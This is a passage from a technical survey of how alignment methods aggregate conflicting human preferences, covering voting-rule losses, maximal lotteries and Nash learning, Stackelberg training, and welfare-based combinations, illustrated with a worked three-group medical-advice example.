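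None of this decides the medical cycle, where each response has one loss. If the tie is broken in the order A, B, C, the method drops C over A, as ranked pairs does. If the order is B, C, A, it drops A over B, and B wins. The order A, C, B is worse, because it drops two majorities when dropping one would do, and leaves the linear programme with no constraint on C. Nasipuri and colleagues also mention weighting each loss by the size of the majority. A then has 0.60, B has 0.65 and C has 0.75, so the order is A, B, C and the method drops the weakest majority, C over A. A developer who expects cycles should use those weights, or run ranked pairs first and pass the surviving majorities to the linear programme.

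The guarantees also apply only to scores that include the slack. Slack exists only for responses in the training data, so the deployed reward model uses the weighted sum alone, which can reverse some of the constraints. A second version of the programme penalises these reversals but requires more slack.

Nasipuri and colleagues tested this version on 500 questions from a dataset in which five people ranked four statements written by a language model. The weighted sum reversed 1.4% of the majority and unanimous preferences kept as constraints, compared with 17.5% for a linear Bradley-Terry model. For unanimous preferences alone, the figures were 0.4% and 2.2%. The comparison favours the new method because it counts reversals only of preferences the programme was built to satisfy, leaving out any majorities dropped to break cycles. The test shows that the programme can fit majority preferences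 much better than Bradley-Terry, but not that it predicts preferences between new responses better.

### Losses that imitate voting rules

An and colleagues, whose work the first section introduced, build the voting rule into the training loss instead, so that developers can keep their usual training methods. For a vote that prefers response y to response z, their Soft Kemeny loss is

1 / (1 + exp((r(y) − r(z))/T)).

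The loss is close to 0 when y scores far above z and close to 1 when it scores far below. As the temperature T shrinks, the loss becomes a count of disagreements, which Kemeny's rule minimises. An and colleagues prove that in this limit the best-fitting scores give a Kemeny ranking, or the best ranking that the reward model can represent. This guarantee does apply in a cycle. In the medical example, with unrestricted scores and equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores give the ranking A, B, C.

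This works only if the temperature T is small. When the gaps between scores are small compared with T, the loss is almost a straight line and each vote pushes the two scores apart by the same amount, so the total push on each response is proportional to its wins minus its losses, which is the Borda count again. In the medical example, training from equal scores raises B twice as fast as A at first, and A overtakes B only after the gaps have grown. If training stops early, the developers may get the Borda winner, which they chose this loss to avoid.

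The result of training can also depend on the starting scores. If they begin far apart in the order B, C, A, the loss is nearly flat and training may keep that order, even though it has more disagreements. The theorem concerns the best possible scores, and An and colleagues do not claim that training finds them.

*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents* (2024) had already used a loss of this kind. Its analysis implies that if there is a Condorcet winner, raising that winner's score always lowers the loss, so no finite set of scores is best. The medical cycle has no best finite scores either, because the loss keeps falling as the gaps in the order A, B, C widen. Developers therefore need to limit the scores, but a tight limit keeps the gaps small and moves the result back towards Borda.

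An and colleagues' other loss, Soft Copeland, rewards the model for ranking the preferred response higher, but gives almost no extra credit for a wide gap and adds a small penalty on large gaps. They prove, for one pair at a time, that the best gap favours the majority's choice. In a cycle the model cannot follow every majority, so the theorem doesn't determine the outcome. The loss doesn't reproduce Copeland's tie in the medical example either. Opposing votes cancel, so each pair still counts in proportion to the majority's lead, and with a very small penalty the best order is the one that satisfies the largest total lead. That order is A, B, C, with 30 + 50 − 20 = 60 points, which is also Kemeny's ranking.

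In simulations with five, seven or nine responses, some of them with cyclic preferences, Soft Kemeny came closer than Bradley-Terry to the Kemeny ranking, and Soft Copeland usually found the Copeland winner when the majorities were stable. Each response had its own free score, so the simulations do not test what happens when a reward model computes scores from shared features. Shared features matter for Kemeny in particular, because Ge and colleagues show that the linear version of the rule can rank a response below one that every voter likes less, although An and colleagues list that version as Pareto optimal.

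## Training toward a probability mix of responses

Each rule in the previous section picks one response, and in a cycle a majority prefers some other response to the one picked. Developers can instead train the model to give several responses with chosen probabilities. The best-known target is the maximal lottery, a probability mix of responses that no other mix beats on average in pairwise votes. Germain Kreweras described it in 1965 and Peter Fishburn in 1984. Nash learning, a family of training methods, approximates it.

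### The game behind the lottery

Suppose two players each choose a response without seeing the other's choice. The first player's payoff is the margin, which is the share of people who prefer the first player's response minus the share who prefer the second player's. The second player receives the same number with the opposite sign. In the medical example, the first player chooses a row, the second a column, and the first player's payoffs are:

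| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.30 | −0.20 |
| B | −0.30 | 0 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.20 | −0.50 | 0 |

The players may also choose at random. If the first uses the mix p and the second uses the mix q, the first player's average payoff is

Σ p(y) × M(y, z) × q(z),

summed over all pairs of responses, where M(y, z) is the margin of y over z. The mix p is a maximal lottery if this average is at least zero for every q. It is enough to check rivals who always give the same response, because the payoff against any other rival is an average of those.

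A maximal lottery always exists because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved in 1928. *Unregularized Linear Convergence in Zero-Sum Game from Preference Feedback* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) applies the theorem to preferences. In a game with finitely many choices where one player's gain is the other's loss, the theorem shows that the highest average payoff the first player can guarantee, v, equals the lowest to which the second player can hold the first. In the preference game both players have the same choices and mirrored payoffs, so the highest average payoff the second player can guarantee is also v, and the lowest to which they can hold the first player is −v. Therefore v = −v, and v is zero. A mix that guarantees zero is a maximal lottery. When both players use it, they are at a Nash equilibrium, where neither can gain by changing only their own mix.

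### Solving the medical example

Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. If all three are positive, a rival who always gives any one of them must break even against the mix:

- Against A: 0.20c − 0.30b = 0
- Against B: 0.30a − 0.50c = 0
- Against C: 0.50b − 0.20a = 0

The first equation gives c = 1.5b and the third gives a = 2.5b. Since the probabilities add up to 1, the lottery gives A 50%, B 20% and C 30%. Each response's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two.

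C gets more weight than B, although C has the lowest Borda count and B has the highest because of its 75% win over C. In the game, the mix needs C to counter a rival that always gives A. That rival gains 30 points whenever the mix produces B and loses 20 whenever it produces C, so the mix needs 1.5 times as much C as B to break even. The size of B's win over C determines how much A the mix contains, because A is the response that beats B.

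This means that, oddly, a response can gain probability when it loses supporters. Suppose 5 of group 1's 40 percentage points switch to ranking A over C over B, so that the majority for B over C falls from 75% to 70%. The lottery becomes A 44%, B 22% and C 33%, which gives B a higher probability than before even though fewer people prefer it to C.

The lottery also favors a compromise response. When response E from the previous section, which everyone ranks second or third, is included, the lottery gives E 65%, A 22%, B 13% and C nothing.

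### When the mix contains only one response

Assuming no ties, a single response is an equilibrium only if it is a Condorcet winner, because otherwise a rival can always give a response that beats it. If there is a Condorcet winner, any mix that includes another response loses on average to a rival who always gives the winner. The equilibrium is therefore mixed exactly when there is no Condorcet winner, as Liu and colleagues prove for Nash learning. They add that a mixed equilibrium contains at least three responses. With only two, one beats the other, and a rival who always gives the better one wins on average.

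Liu and colleagues see this as a way to preserve minority preferences, since Condorcet winners become rare as the number of responses grows. But it protects those preferences only when there is no Condorcet winner, because a response that beats every rival, even by 51% to 49%, gets a probability of 100%.

The mix also uses only responses in the Smith set, a property called Smith consistency. Suppose a mix sometimes gives a response from outside the set. A rival mix could keep only the responses inside the set, in the same relative proportions. The rival ties on average when the original mix gives a Smith response and wins when it gives any other. The original therefore has a negative payoff against the rival and cannot be a maximal lottery. In the medical example, the response with the invented survival statistic gets zero probability.

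### A preference model that can hold a cycle

To train toward the lottery, developers need to estimate the majorities without forcing them into a single order. They replace the reward model with a preference model, a neural network that takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that someone prefers the first. It can return 65%, 75% and 60% for the three links of the medical cycle.

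The General Preference Model, which Yifan Zhang and co-authors proposed in 2024, keeps more of the structure of a reward model. It gives each response a short list of numbers instead of one score. In the smallest version each response has two numbers, (s, t), and the log-odds that the first response beats the second are

s₁t₂ − t₁s₂.

Swapping the responses reverses the sign, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. These numbers reproduce the medical example exactly:

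| Response | s | t |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| B | −1.073 | 0.619 |
| C | −1.073 | −0.405 |

For A against B, the formula gives 1 × 0.619 − 0 × (−1.073) = 0.619, the log-odds of a 65% majority. The other two pairs give 1.099 and 0.405, which also match the data. Two numbers per response are enough for any three responses, but larger sets may need more.

The General Preference Model was tested on cyclic preferences constructed for the purpose. The test is evidence that the model can represent cycles, but it does not establish that annotators' real preferences contain them.

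### Nash learning and self-play

Rémi Munos and co-authors introduced Nash learning from human feedback in 2023. The method works as follows:

1. Developers train a preference model on the comparisons.
2. The language model writes a response to a prompt. An opponent, which blends the current model with the starting model, writes another.
3. The preference model estimates the probability that the first response wins. This probability, minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, is the reward.
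4. Training raises the probability of responses with above-average rewards, but limits how far the model can move in one step.
5. The opponent is rebuilt from the updated model, and the process repeats.

A response's reward now depends on what the opponent writes instead of being fixed. Without the penalty, training can settle only at a mix against which all the responses in use win equally often. If no unused response wins more often against it, that mix is a maximal lottery.

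Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that the maximal lottery solves the Nash learning objective. If a tie counts as half a win, a response's share of wins is ½ plus half its margin, so maximising the worst-case share also maximises the worst-case margin. The result also holds for forced choices, provided that people who are indifferent choose at random. Showing the two responses in random order removes a bias towards the first but not a preference for shorter answers, which was enough to create a false link in the earlier forced-choice example.

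Self-play variants use one model as both players. In Self-Play Preference Optimization (SPO; Swamy et al., 2024), the model writes several responses to the same prompt, and each response's reward is its average probability of beating the others, as judged by the preference model. An ordinary reinforcement learning step then updates the model. After training, the method returns an equal mixture of all versions of the model from the run. Other variants use different updates. SPPO changes response probabilities according to observed win rates, while INPO (Iterative Nash Policy Optimization) minimizes a squared loss over pairs of responses without estimating each win rate separately.

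Self-play approximates the lottery because a model playing against itself wins exactly half the time on average. No-regret learning algorithms ensure that no fixed response would have exceeded the model's average win rate over the whole run by more than a small amount ε. No response therefore wins more than ½ + ε of the time against the average of all the model's versions, which is nearly the definition of a maximal lottery.

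### The colour experiments

Maura-Rivero and colleagues compared SPO with RLHF using copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. They asked the model for its favourite colour. For each population, they generated 2,048 comparisons by drawing two colours and a person at random and recording that person's choice. They used one copy of Gemma as the reward model for RLHF, trained a second with RLHF and trained a third with SPO.

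| Population | RLHF | SPO |
|---|---|---|
| The five people in the earlier colour example | Red almost always | Blue almost always |
| The same people, choosing only between red and blue | Blue almost always | Blue almost always |
| Three equal groups in a cycle | One colour (green) always | Each colour about 33% |

Blue is the Condorcet winner in the first two populations. The results match the theory, but the experiment leaves out most of what makes the problem hard. The SPO run used each colour's share of votes in the dataset instead of a trained preference model, so it had no errors from learning preferences. The answers were single words, and there were at most three possible responses.

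The cyclic test is also less demanding than it looks. Its groups are equal, so the maximal lottery is the uniform mix. The SPO runs included a bonus for randomness, and 10% of every training batch was a uniform sample of the three colours. Both push the model towards that mix. A population split 40%, 35% and 25% would have been a better test, because its lottery is 50%, 20% and 30%, and a bonus for randomness would pull the model away from it.

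Maura-Rivero and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that the lottery is independent of irrelevant alternatives, since adding green did not change its choice between red and blue. This property holds when there is a Condorcet winner. In the medical cycle, the lottery gives A 50% and C 30%, but if B is removed it always chooses C, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and C.

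They also cite a 2020 theorem by Brandl and Brandt that uses a different version of independence, in which the collective comparison of two mixes depends only on people's preferences over mixes of the responses in those two mixes. Under some assumptions about how people compare mixes, only one method satisfies this condition, treats all voters equally and respects unanimous preferences. Its top choice is the maximal lottery. This does not contradict Arrow's theorem, because the collective comparison need not be a ranking. For example, a single response counts as a mix, and the single responses in the medical example still form a cycle.

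### Payoffs that keep the guarantees

Developers can replace the win probability in the game with a function of it. *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) works out which functions preserve the properties above. Let Ψ(t) be the payoff when a share t of people prefers the first player's response, and assume there are no ties.

- The solution is always the Condorcet winner, when there is one, if and only if Ψ(t) is at least Ψ(½) for every majority and below Ψ(½) for every minority.
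- If Ψ is continuous at ½, the solution always stays in the Smith set if and only if Ψ(t) + Ψ(1 − t) = 2Ψ(½) for every t and Ψ(t) is below Ψ(½) for every minority.

The first condition is easy to meet, because only the direction of each majority matters. A preference model with inaccurate percentages still leads to the Condorcet winner if it gets the majorities right and treats two identical responses as a tie. However, a small error can reverse a narrow majority.

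The second condition requires a win to add exactly as much to the payoff as the corresponding loss subtracts. Suppose a developer counts losses double. Let A, B and C form a cycle in which each response beats the next by 60% to 40%, and let a fourth response, G, lose to all three by 51% to 49%. An equal mix of A, B and C has an average payoff of (0.20 − 0.40 + 0)/3 = −0.067 against any of the three. Always giving G has a payoff of −0.04 at worst, so the solution is G, the only response outside the Smith set.

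This condition also applies to the preference model. Its estimates that response A is preferred to B and that B is preferred to A must add up to 100%, and Shi and colleagues point out that several models in use do not guarantee this. The General Preference Model does. With other models, developers can average the estimate for one order with 100% minus the estimate for the other.

Payoffs that meet both conditions can still produce different mixes. In the medical example:

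| Payoff | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| Log-odds of the majority | 52% | 19% | 29% |
| Only who won | 33% | 33% | 33% |

Smith consistency therefore determines which responses the model may give, but not how often it should give each of them.

Some developers would rather have the model's probabilities match people's preferences. If 51% of people prefer one response and 49% the other, the model would give them 51% and 49% of the time. Shi and colleagues call this preference matching. They consider games in which the payoff for two different responses can be any smooth function of the ratio of their target probabilities, and the payoff for two identical responses can be any constant. They prove that no such payoff makes every possible target the game's unique solution.

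If a unique solution uses every response, each choice by the opponent must lead to the same average payoff. The proof moves a little probability between two responses and shows that no smooth function can keep these average payoffs equal for every target. Some payoffs work if they can depend on the number of possible responses, but for a language model that number is enormous and unknown. The theorem does not rule out other methods. In 2024, Xiao and co-authors achieved preference matching with a modified form of RLHF, for preferences that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

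### Getting training to settle

Training may not reach an equilibrium even when one exists. Suppose the model starts by giving A, B and C equally often. Apart from the tie with itself, each response's win rate against this mix is proportional to its Borda count, so the first step favours B, which has the highest count. As B becomes more common, A wins more often because it beats B. Once A is common, C gains because it beats A, and then B gains because it beats C. The probabilities keep moving around the cycle.

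The standard update multiplies each response's probability by an exponential of its win rate, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. When the equilibrium gives every response some probability, as in the medical example, this update never brings the model closer to it, because the KL divergence from the equilibrium to the current model changes only through the rescaling, which cannot reduce it. Smaller steps only slow the drift.

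The average of the versions can still approach the equilibrium, by the no-regret argument. But deploying the average would mean storing every version and choosing one at random for each answer, which Chen and colleagues reject because it would take far too many resources. They want last-iterate convergence, in which the final version of the model is itself close to the equilibrium.

A penalty for moving away from the starting model helps training settle, but it changes the destination. With a penalty τ, the solution π satisfies

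π(y) proportional to π₀(y) × exp(P(y beats π)/τ),

where π₀ is the starting model and P(y beats π) is y's win rate against the solution itself. The table gives the solutions for the medical example.

| Penalty τ | Start: A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | Start: A 80%, B 8%, C 12% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A 34%, B 34%, C 32% | A 80%, B 7%, C 13% |
| 0.1 | A 44%, B 32%, C 24% | A 72%, B 5%, C 23% |
| 0.01 | A 51%, B 21%, C 28% | A 50%, B 17%, C 32% |
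| None | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% | A 50%, B 20%, C 30% |

At τ = 0.01, the result is close to the lottery from both starting points, whereas the reward model in the earlier section gave B over 99% of the time.

Chen and colleagues study optimistic multiplicative weights, a method without a penalty. Each round, the model first makes a trial update based on the previous round's win rates. The method then measures win rates against this trial version and uses them to update the model from its pre-trial state. In effect, each player responds to the opponent's expected next strategy, which counters the circling. After an initial period that can include swings, the distance between the latest version and the equilibrium shrinks exponentially.

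Their proof requires an equilibrium that gives every response some probability. The medical cycle has such an equilibrium, but adding the response with the invented statistic removes it, because the lottery never picks that response. A language model can always write bad responses, so the assumption fails on almost any real prompt. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not cover every set of preferences. The guaranteed speed also falls with the cube of the smallest probability in the equilibrium, though they believe this bound is loose.

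In simulations with 10 responses, the method converged on every preference matrix tested, while methods with a penalty stopped short by a distance that depended on the penalty. It also outperformed competing methods when a neural network chose among 100 responses. Limited computing resources prevented a test on a language model.

A second obstacle is that training can learn only about responses the model writes. If the medical model almost never writes C, comparisons will show only that A beats B, and training will push it towards always giving A. *Efficient Exploration for Iterative Nash Preference Optimization* (Nan, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that INPO, which samples from the current model, can need exponentially more samples as the penalty shrinks. With a penalty of 0.01, the bound implies that a run with 9 billion samples can have at least a 50% chance of staying far from the equilibrium.

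This bound is a worst case, and INPO often does much better. In experiments with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the penalty was at most 0.0025, which makes the bound vastly larger. INPO at its default setting still raised the model's win rate on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark from 34.8% to 53.7%.

They add a term to the loss that keeps each new version close to the model's recent responses, and use a separate sampling policy to find responses on which the data still allow large disagreement. The theoretical version avoids the exponential growth. The practical version reached 58.3% on the same benchmark at its best setting, but at INPO's default step size it scored 52.0%, slightly below INPO. With larger steps it was more stable than INPO, which fell below the untrained starting point.

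In these tests, a reward model supplied the training feedback, so the preferences contained no cycles. Nan and colleagues therefore tested how well the method optimises, but not whether it finds the right mix when majorities conflict.

### Objections to choosing by lot

The lottery's guarantee applies only before the model draws a response. Whichever one it draws, a majority prefers another. Weighted by the lottery's probabilities, the average size of the objecting majority is

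0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 65% + 0.3 × 75% = 65.5%.

If the model always gave A, that figure would be 60%. Defenders of the lottery can reply that the guarantee applies to the policy as a whole. A majority would prefer always giving C to always giving A, but no alternative gets more than half the votes against the lottery on average. This reply is sound for a developer whose policy has to survive comparison with every alternative, but weak for one who cares most about how many users object, which is the case minimax suits.

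The lottery does not choose each group's favourite answer in proportion to the group's size either. Group 2 is 35% of the population, but it gets its first choice, B, 20% of the time and its last choice, A, 50% of the time. Picking a person at random and giving their favourite answer would produce 40% A, 35% B and 25% C.

Another objection is that users get different answers to the same question. Two men with the same medical history could ask about the blood test on the same day, and one could get a recommendation while the other is sent to his doctor. Pásztor and colleagues consider this randomness undesirable where consistency and reliability are critical. Liu and colleagues reply, in effect, that a single fixed answer suppresses minority views, especially on questions of opinion. This reply is weaker for medical advice, where people might reasonably expect equal treatment. Developers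 could draw one response and use it for everyone, but that would remove the variety the reply depends on.

The lottery also counts each person's preference once, however strong. The margins stay the same even if group 3 regards B as dangerous and the other groups have only mild preferences. All methods that use only majorities have this limitation, because pairwise comparisons do not record how strongly people feel. Welfare-based mixes, covered in the next section, use estimates of how much each group gains or loses.

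### Letting one player move first

Pásztor and colleagues remove the randomness by having the players move in turn. In Stackelberg learning from human feedback, one model, the Leader, writes a response, and a second model, the Follower, sees it and writes another that people are likely to prefer. The Leader's reward is the probability that its response wins, so it learns to write responses that are hard to improve on. Since the Follower always sees the actual response, the Leader gains nothing by randomising. Without penalties, the game has a solution in which neither model chooses at random.

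In the medical example, the Follower's best reply to A is C, which leaves the Leader with 40% of the vote. The best reply to B is A, leaving 35%, and the best reply to C is B, leaving 25%. The Leader therefore gives A, as the minimax rule does. The Leader also shares that rule's flaw of choosing response F from the previous section, which loses to all the others and which the maximal lottery would never give.

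Unlike the other methods, the Follower cycles through all the contenders when it receives its own answers as starting points, moving from A to C, then to B, then back to A. A user can see all three in three successive answers and pick one, whereas drawing from the lottery takes between six and seven answers on average to produce all three. This helps only if users choose among the answers. Without a user to stop it, repeated improvement can follow a chain of majorities to a response that everyone likes less than the first, as in McKelvey's theorem.

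Pásztor and colleagues train the two models together, with the Follower learning faster to keep up with changes in the Leader. They expect this to be more stable than Nash learning because the Follower responds to a known answer instead of a moving opponent. In experiments on language models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the Follower's answers beat those from RLHF and Nash learning, while the Leader performed about as well as the approximate Nash model. The Follower also improved answers from models it had not been trained with. The Follower sees a draft before it answers, so part of its advantage comes from having a second attempt.

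## Weighing groups by welfare instead of majorities

Developers can account for how strongly people feel by estimating separate scores for each group and training the model to maximise a combination of them. These welfare methods produce an answer even when majorities form a cycle, but only if a point represents the same strength of preference in every group.

### Three ways to combine the groups' scores

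A group's score for a policy is the average of its scores for the responses, weighted by how often the model gives each one. There are three standard ways to combine the groups' scores:

- The weighted sum, or utilitarian welfare, multiplies each group's score by its share of the population and adds the results.
- The worst-off rule, or egalitarian welfare, maximises the score of whichever group has the lowest.
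- The weighted product, or Nash welfare, raises each group's score to the power of its share and multiplies the results, so a single group at zero makes the whole product zero.

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) brought the worst-off rule into RLHF. In the same year, Zhong and co-authors trained policies on all three objectives, using a separate reward for each party, according to *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026).

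Suppose each group in the medical example gives 2 points to its first choice, 1 to its second and 0 to its last. The weighted sum is 1.05 for A, 1.10 for B and 0.85 for C, so B wins. Because the points are evenly spaced, the sum is the Borda count again. But if group 1 values its middle choice, B, at 0.8 instead of 1, B drops to 1.02 and A wins, although no group's ranking has changed.

Under the worst-off rule, any single response scores 0, because it is some group's last choice. Each response gives 2 points to one group, 1 to another and 0 to the third, so the groups' scores add up to 3 under any mix of responses. The lowest score therefore cannot exceed 1, and only the uniform mix gives every group 1.

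When the groups' scores total 3, the weighted product is highest if each group's score is proportional to its size, which means scores of 1.20, 1.05 and 0.75. Choosing A 38%, B 43% and C 18% of the time produces those scores.

| Rule | A | B | C | Group 1's score | Group 2's score | Group 3's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0% | 100% | 0% | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Worst-off | 33% | 33% | 33% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
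| Weighted product | 38% | 43% | 18% | 1.20 | 1.05 | 0.75 |

None of these rules can produce a cycle, because each ranks policies by a single number. The winner is still not majority-stable, since 65% of people prefer A to B. Arrow's theorem does not apply to these rules because they use more than rankings, but the developer has to obtain that extra information.

### Whether the scores are comparable

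The statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that comparisons identify only differences between rewards, so developers have to choose the zero point themselves. The unit is also a problem, because in the Bradley-Terry model it reflects how consistently a group chooses. A lead of one point means that people choose the higher-scoring response 73% of the time, so a group that cares deeply but reads hastily would get small score differences. In the medical example, members of the same group never disagree, so no finite scores fit their choices, and the points 2, 1 and 0 are an assumption.

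The table below changes the points while leaving every group's ranking as it was.

| Points | Weighted sum | Worst-off | Weighted product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 1, 0 for every group | B | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% | A 38%, B 43%, C 18% |
| Group 1: 2, 0.8, 0 | A | A 36%, B 33%, C 31% | A 43%, B 39%, C 18% |
| Group 3: 4, 2, 0 | C | A 33%, B 53%, C 13% | A 38%, B 43%, C 18% |
| Group 1: 3, 2, 1 | B | A 0%, B 33%, C 67% | A 7%, B 47%, C 47% |

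Doubling group 3's scores makes its favourite, C, win under the weighted sum. Under the worst-off rule, the same change lowers C to 13%, because group 3 now looks better off than the others. The outcome under the weighted product does not depend on the unit of each group's scores, but it does depend on their zero point. Adding one point to all of group 1's scores cuts A from 38% to 7% under this rule.

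In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) use this to argue for the weighted sum. They prove that only a weighted sum, plus a constant, orders the responses identically for every set of rewards consistent with the same choices. This rules out the worst-off rule and the weighted product. They favour population shares as the weights, arguing that any others count people unequally.

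Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, reject the weighted sum for nearly the same reason. If one person's rewards double, that person's best policy stays the same, but the policy that maximizes the sum may change. Shirali and colleagues disagree with them only because the two papers start from different data. Alamdari and colleagues learn each person's rewards from that person's best policy, which fixes neither the unit nor the zero point of the rewards. Shirali and colleagues learn them from noisy choices and assume that everyone's noise has the same form, which fixes the unit. The case for the weighted sum therefore depends on the assumption that consistent choices show strong preferences.

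A classical argument also supports adding utilities, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) applies it to RLHF. In 1955 John Harsanyi assumed that individuals and society both rank gambles by expected utility, that society treats people symmetrically, and that society is indifferent whenever every individual is. He showed that society must then maximise the sum of individual utilities. But the zero and unit of each person's utility scale are arbitrary under expected utility, so a developer needs a way to match people's units before treating them symmetrically, and the theorem doesn't provide one.

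A common remedy is to measure each group's scores from its worst outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), which tests language models in strategic games, does this for Nash welfare, using each player's lowest payoff. The lowest payoff in a game is fixed, but a language model can always write a worse response. Suppose we add the response with the invented survival statistic, which everyone ranks last, and give it 0 points. Each group's first, second and third choices among the other responses are then worth 3, 2 and 1 points. The mix of responses that maximizes the weighted product changes from A 38%, B 43% and C 18% to A 43%, B 53% and C 3%, although the model never gives the new response.

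### Learning the average score

Even a developer who accepts the weighted sum cannot compute it from anonymous votes. Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can learn the ranking by average reward without some information about who chose what, as soon as there are two responses and two types of user. They illustrate the problem with three equally common types judging summaries:

| Type | Short | Medium | Long |
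|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers long | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Prefers short | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average, but it wins 50.3% of the votes against each of the others because the third type's slight preference counts almost as much in a vote as a strong one. An ordinary fit therefore ranks the medium summary first.

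Shirali and colleagues estimated how often the Borda ranking depends on which options people happen to compare, using 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated rewards for groups of respondents and simulated the votes. Changing how often each option appeared in comparisons altered the Borda ranking on 306 questions (20%) and the top answer on 136. The average reward does not depend on those frequencies.

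They also find a training loss that does recover the average when one member of every group judges each pair. In the Bradley-Terry model, the odds that a member of a group prefers response y to z are exp(d), where d is the group's score difference. Multiplying these odds across groups gives the odds that all the groups choose y rather than all choosing z, which equal the exponential of the sum of the differences. The unanimous pairs are therefore enough to estimate the average difference. But the loss discards every pair on which anyone disagrees. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, any loss of this direct kind that reliably finds the best policy must also discard these pairs. In the medical example the groups never agree on a pair, so the loss would have no data.

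Their experiment with Llama-3-8B, a language model from Meta, simulated three types of annotator, who preferred long, short or medium-length text. The new loss raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for a reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for direct preference optimisation. For the training data, they redrew the choices for each pair until all three types agreed. Real annotators with firm opinions would not reach agreement this way, so the gains are a best case.

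A less demanding correction needs only two labels from the same annotator. The gap between the pooled vote and the vote that the average score would predict depends mostly on how much score differences vary between people, and these pairs of labels are enough to estimate that variance. The most practical option may be to train a reward model for each group, average their scores and relabel the data with the result. This uses every comparison, but the developer has to know the groups and store several models.

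*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that the remaining optimisation is simpler if each person's welfare is linear in the model's behaviour. One list of numbers can then summarise everything about a model that affects welfare, and maximising the weighted sum becomes a linear problem over the achievable lists. Welfare may not be linear for a group that objects strongly to rare but terrible answers.

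### Rules that need no common scale

Alamdari and colleagues avoid the question of units by replacing each person's score for a policy with a rank, the fraction of all possible policies that the person likes less. Doubling a person's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change this fraction. Their max-quantile rule chooses the policy whose lowest fraction across people is highest.

In the medical example, each group prefers the uniform mix to exactly half of all possible mixes of A, B and C. No other mix does as well for all three groups, because their scores always add up to 3, so any other mix leaves some group below 1. Alamdari and colleagues prove that there is always a policy that each person prefers to at least 1/e, or about 37%, of all policies, however many people there are and however much they disagree.

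This fraction doesn't depend on an arbitrary choice of scale, but it does depend on an arbitrary choice of which responses are on the list. If the language model writes A in two near-identical versions, a typical random mix contains more A, so group 1 needs more A to do better than half of the mixes. The max-quantile rule then raises A's total share from 33% to about half.

They tested the rules on a simulated inspector who can visit only one of five warehouses at a time. The agents cared about different warehouses, and the simulation multiplied each agent's penalties by a random factor. The table shows the Gini index, which is 0 when everyone does equally well, and Nash welfare, where higher is better. Both use each agent's returns, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

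| Rule | Gini, 5 agents | Nash welfare, 5 agents | Gini, 10 agents | Nash welfare, 10 agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Worst-off | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The sum and the worst-off rule were bound to do badly here because they used the randomly scaled rewards, while the evaluation removed the scales. The experiment still shows how much damage mismatched units can do, since the sum almost ignored one agent. Alamdari and colleagues estimated the ranks by sampling 500,000 random policies, and nobody could sample a language model's possible policies so thoroughly.

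### Finding groups that nobody has labelled

When the data do not identify the annotators' groups, Chakraborty and colleagues infer them from the choices themselves:

1. The developer decides how many groups there are and starts with one reward model for each.
2. Each annotator joins the group whose reward model makes that annotator's choices most likely.
3. Each reward model trains on the choices of its own annotators.
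4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the groups stop changing.

A latent class model is a softer version that gives each annotator a probability of belonging to each group. Both methods need several choices from the same person. In the medical example, someone who has only preferred A to B has a 62% chance of being in group 1 and a 38% chance of being in group 3. Their choice on a second pair shows which group they are in, provided that they make no mistakes and that these three groups are the only ones.

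Once each group has a reward model, training repeatedly measures each group's average reward under the current policy and takes one reinforcement learning step in favour of the group with the lowest average.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested the worst-off rule on GPT-2, a small language model, with 80% of the simulated preferences favouring positive film reviews and 20% favouring short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but long reviews, while the worst-off rule produced reviews that were both positive and short. This was an easy case because one review can satisfy both groups, whereas no answer to the medical question can.

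A second test used Tulu2-7B, a larger open model, and GPT-4 in place of human annotators. The clustering sorted all 60 training users correctly into two groups within four rounds. A single reward model trained on ten times as many users from one group as from the other predicted the majority's choices 71.6% of the time and the minority's 42.0%. On the three datasets, the policy trained for the worst-off group beat the untrained model for the second group 60.0%, 56.0% and 55.6% of the time, while a policy trained with the ten-to-one reward model did so about 45% of the time. But the clustering started from equal numbers of both groups, so the fairer comparison is with a policy whose single reward model was also trained on equal numbers, which scored 52.0%, 54.0% and 52.6%. With 50 test prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 7 points, so leads of 2 to 8 points are weak evidence.

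The number of groups also affects the outcome. If a developer allows only two groups in the medical example, and the clustering merges groups 1 and 3, their averaged scores favour A. The worst-off rule then gives A 46%, B 54% and C nothing, so group 3's score falls from 1 to 0.46, though neither of the two remaining groups appears neglected. The merge does not change the weighted sum if the merged scores are true averages, but a reward model trained on the merged group's pooled votes would not recover true averages.

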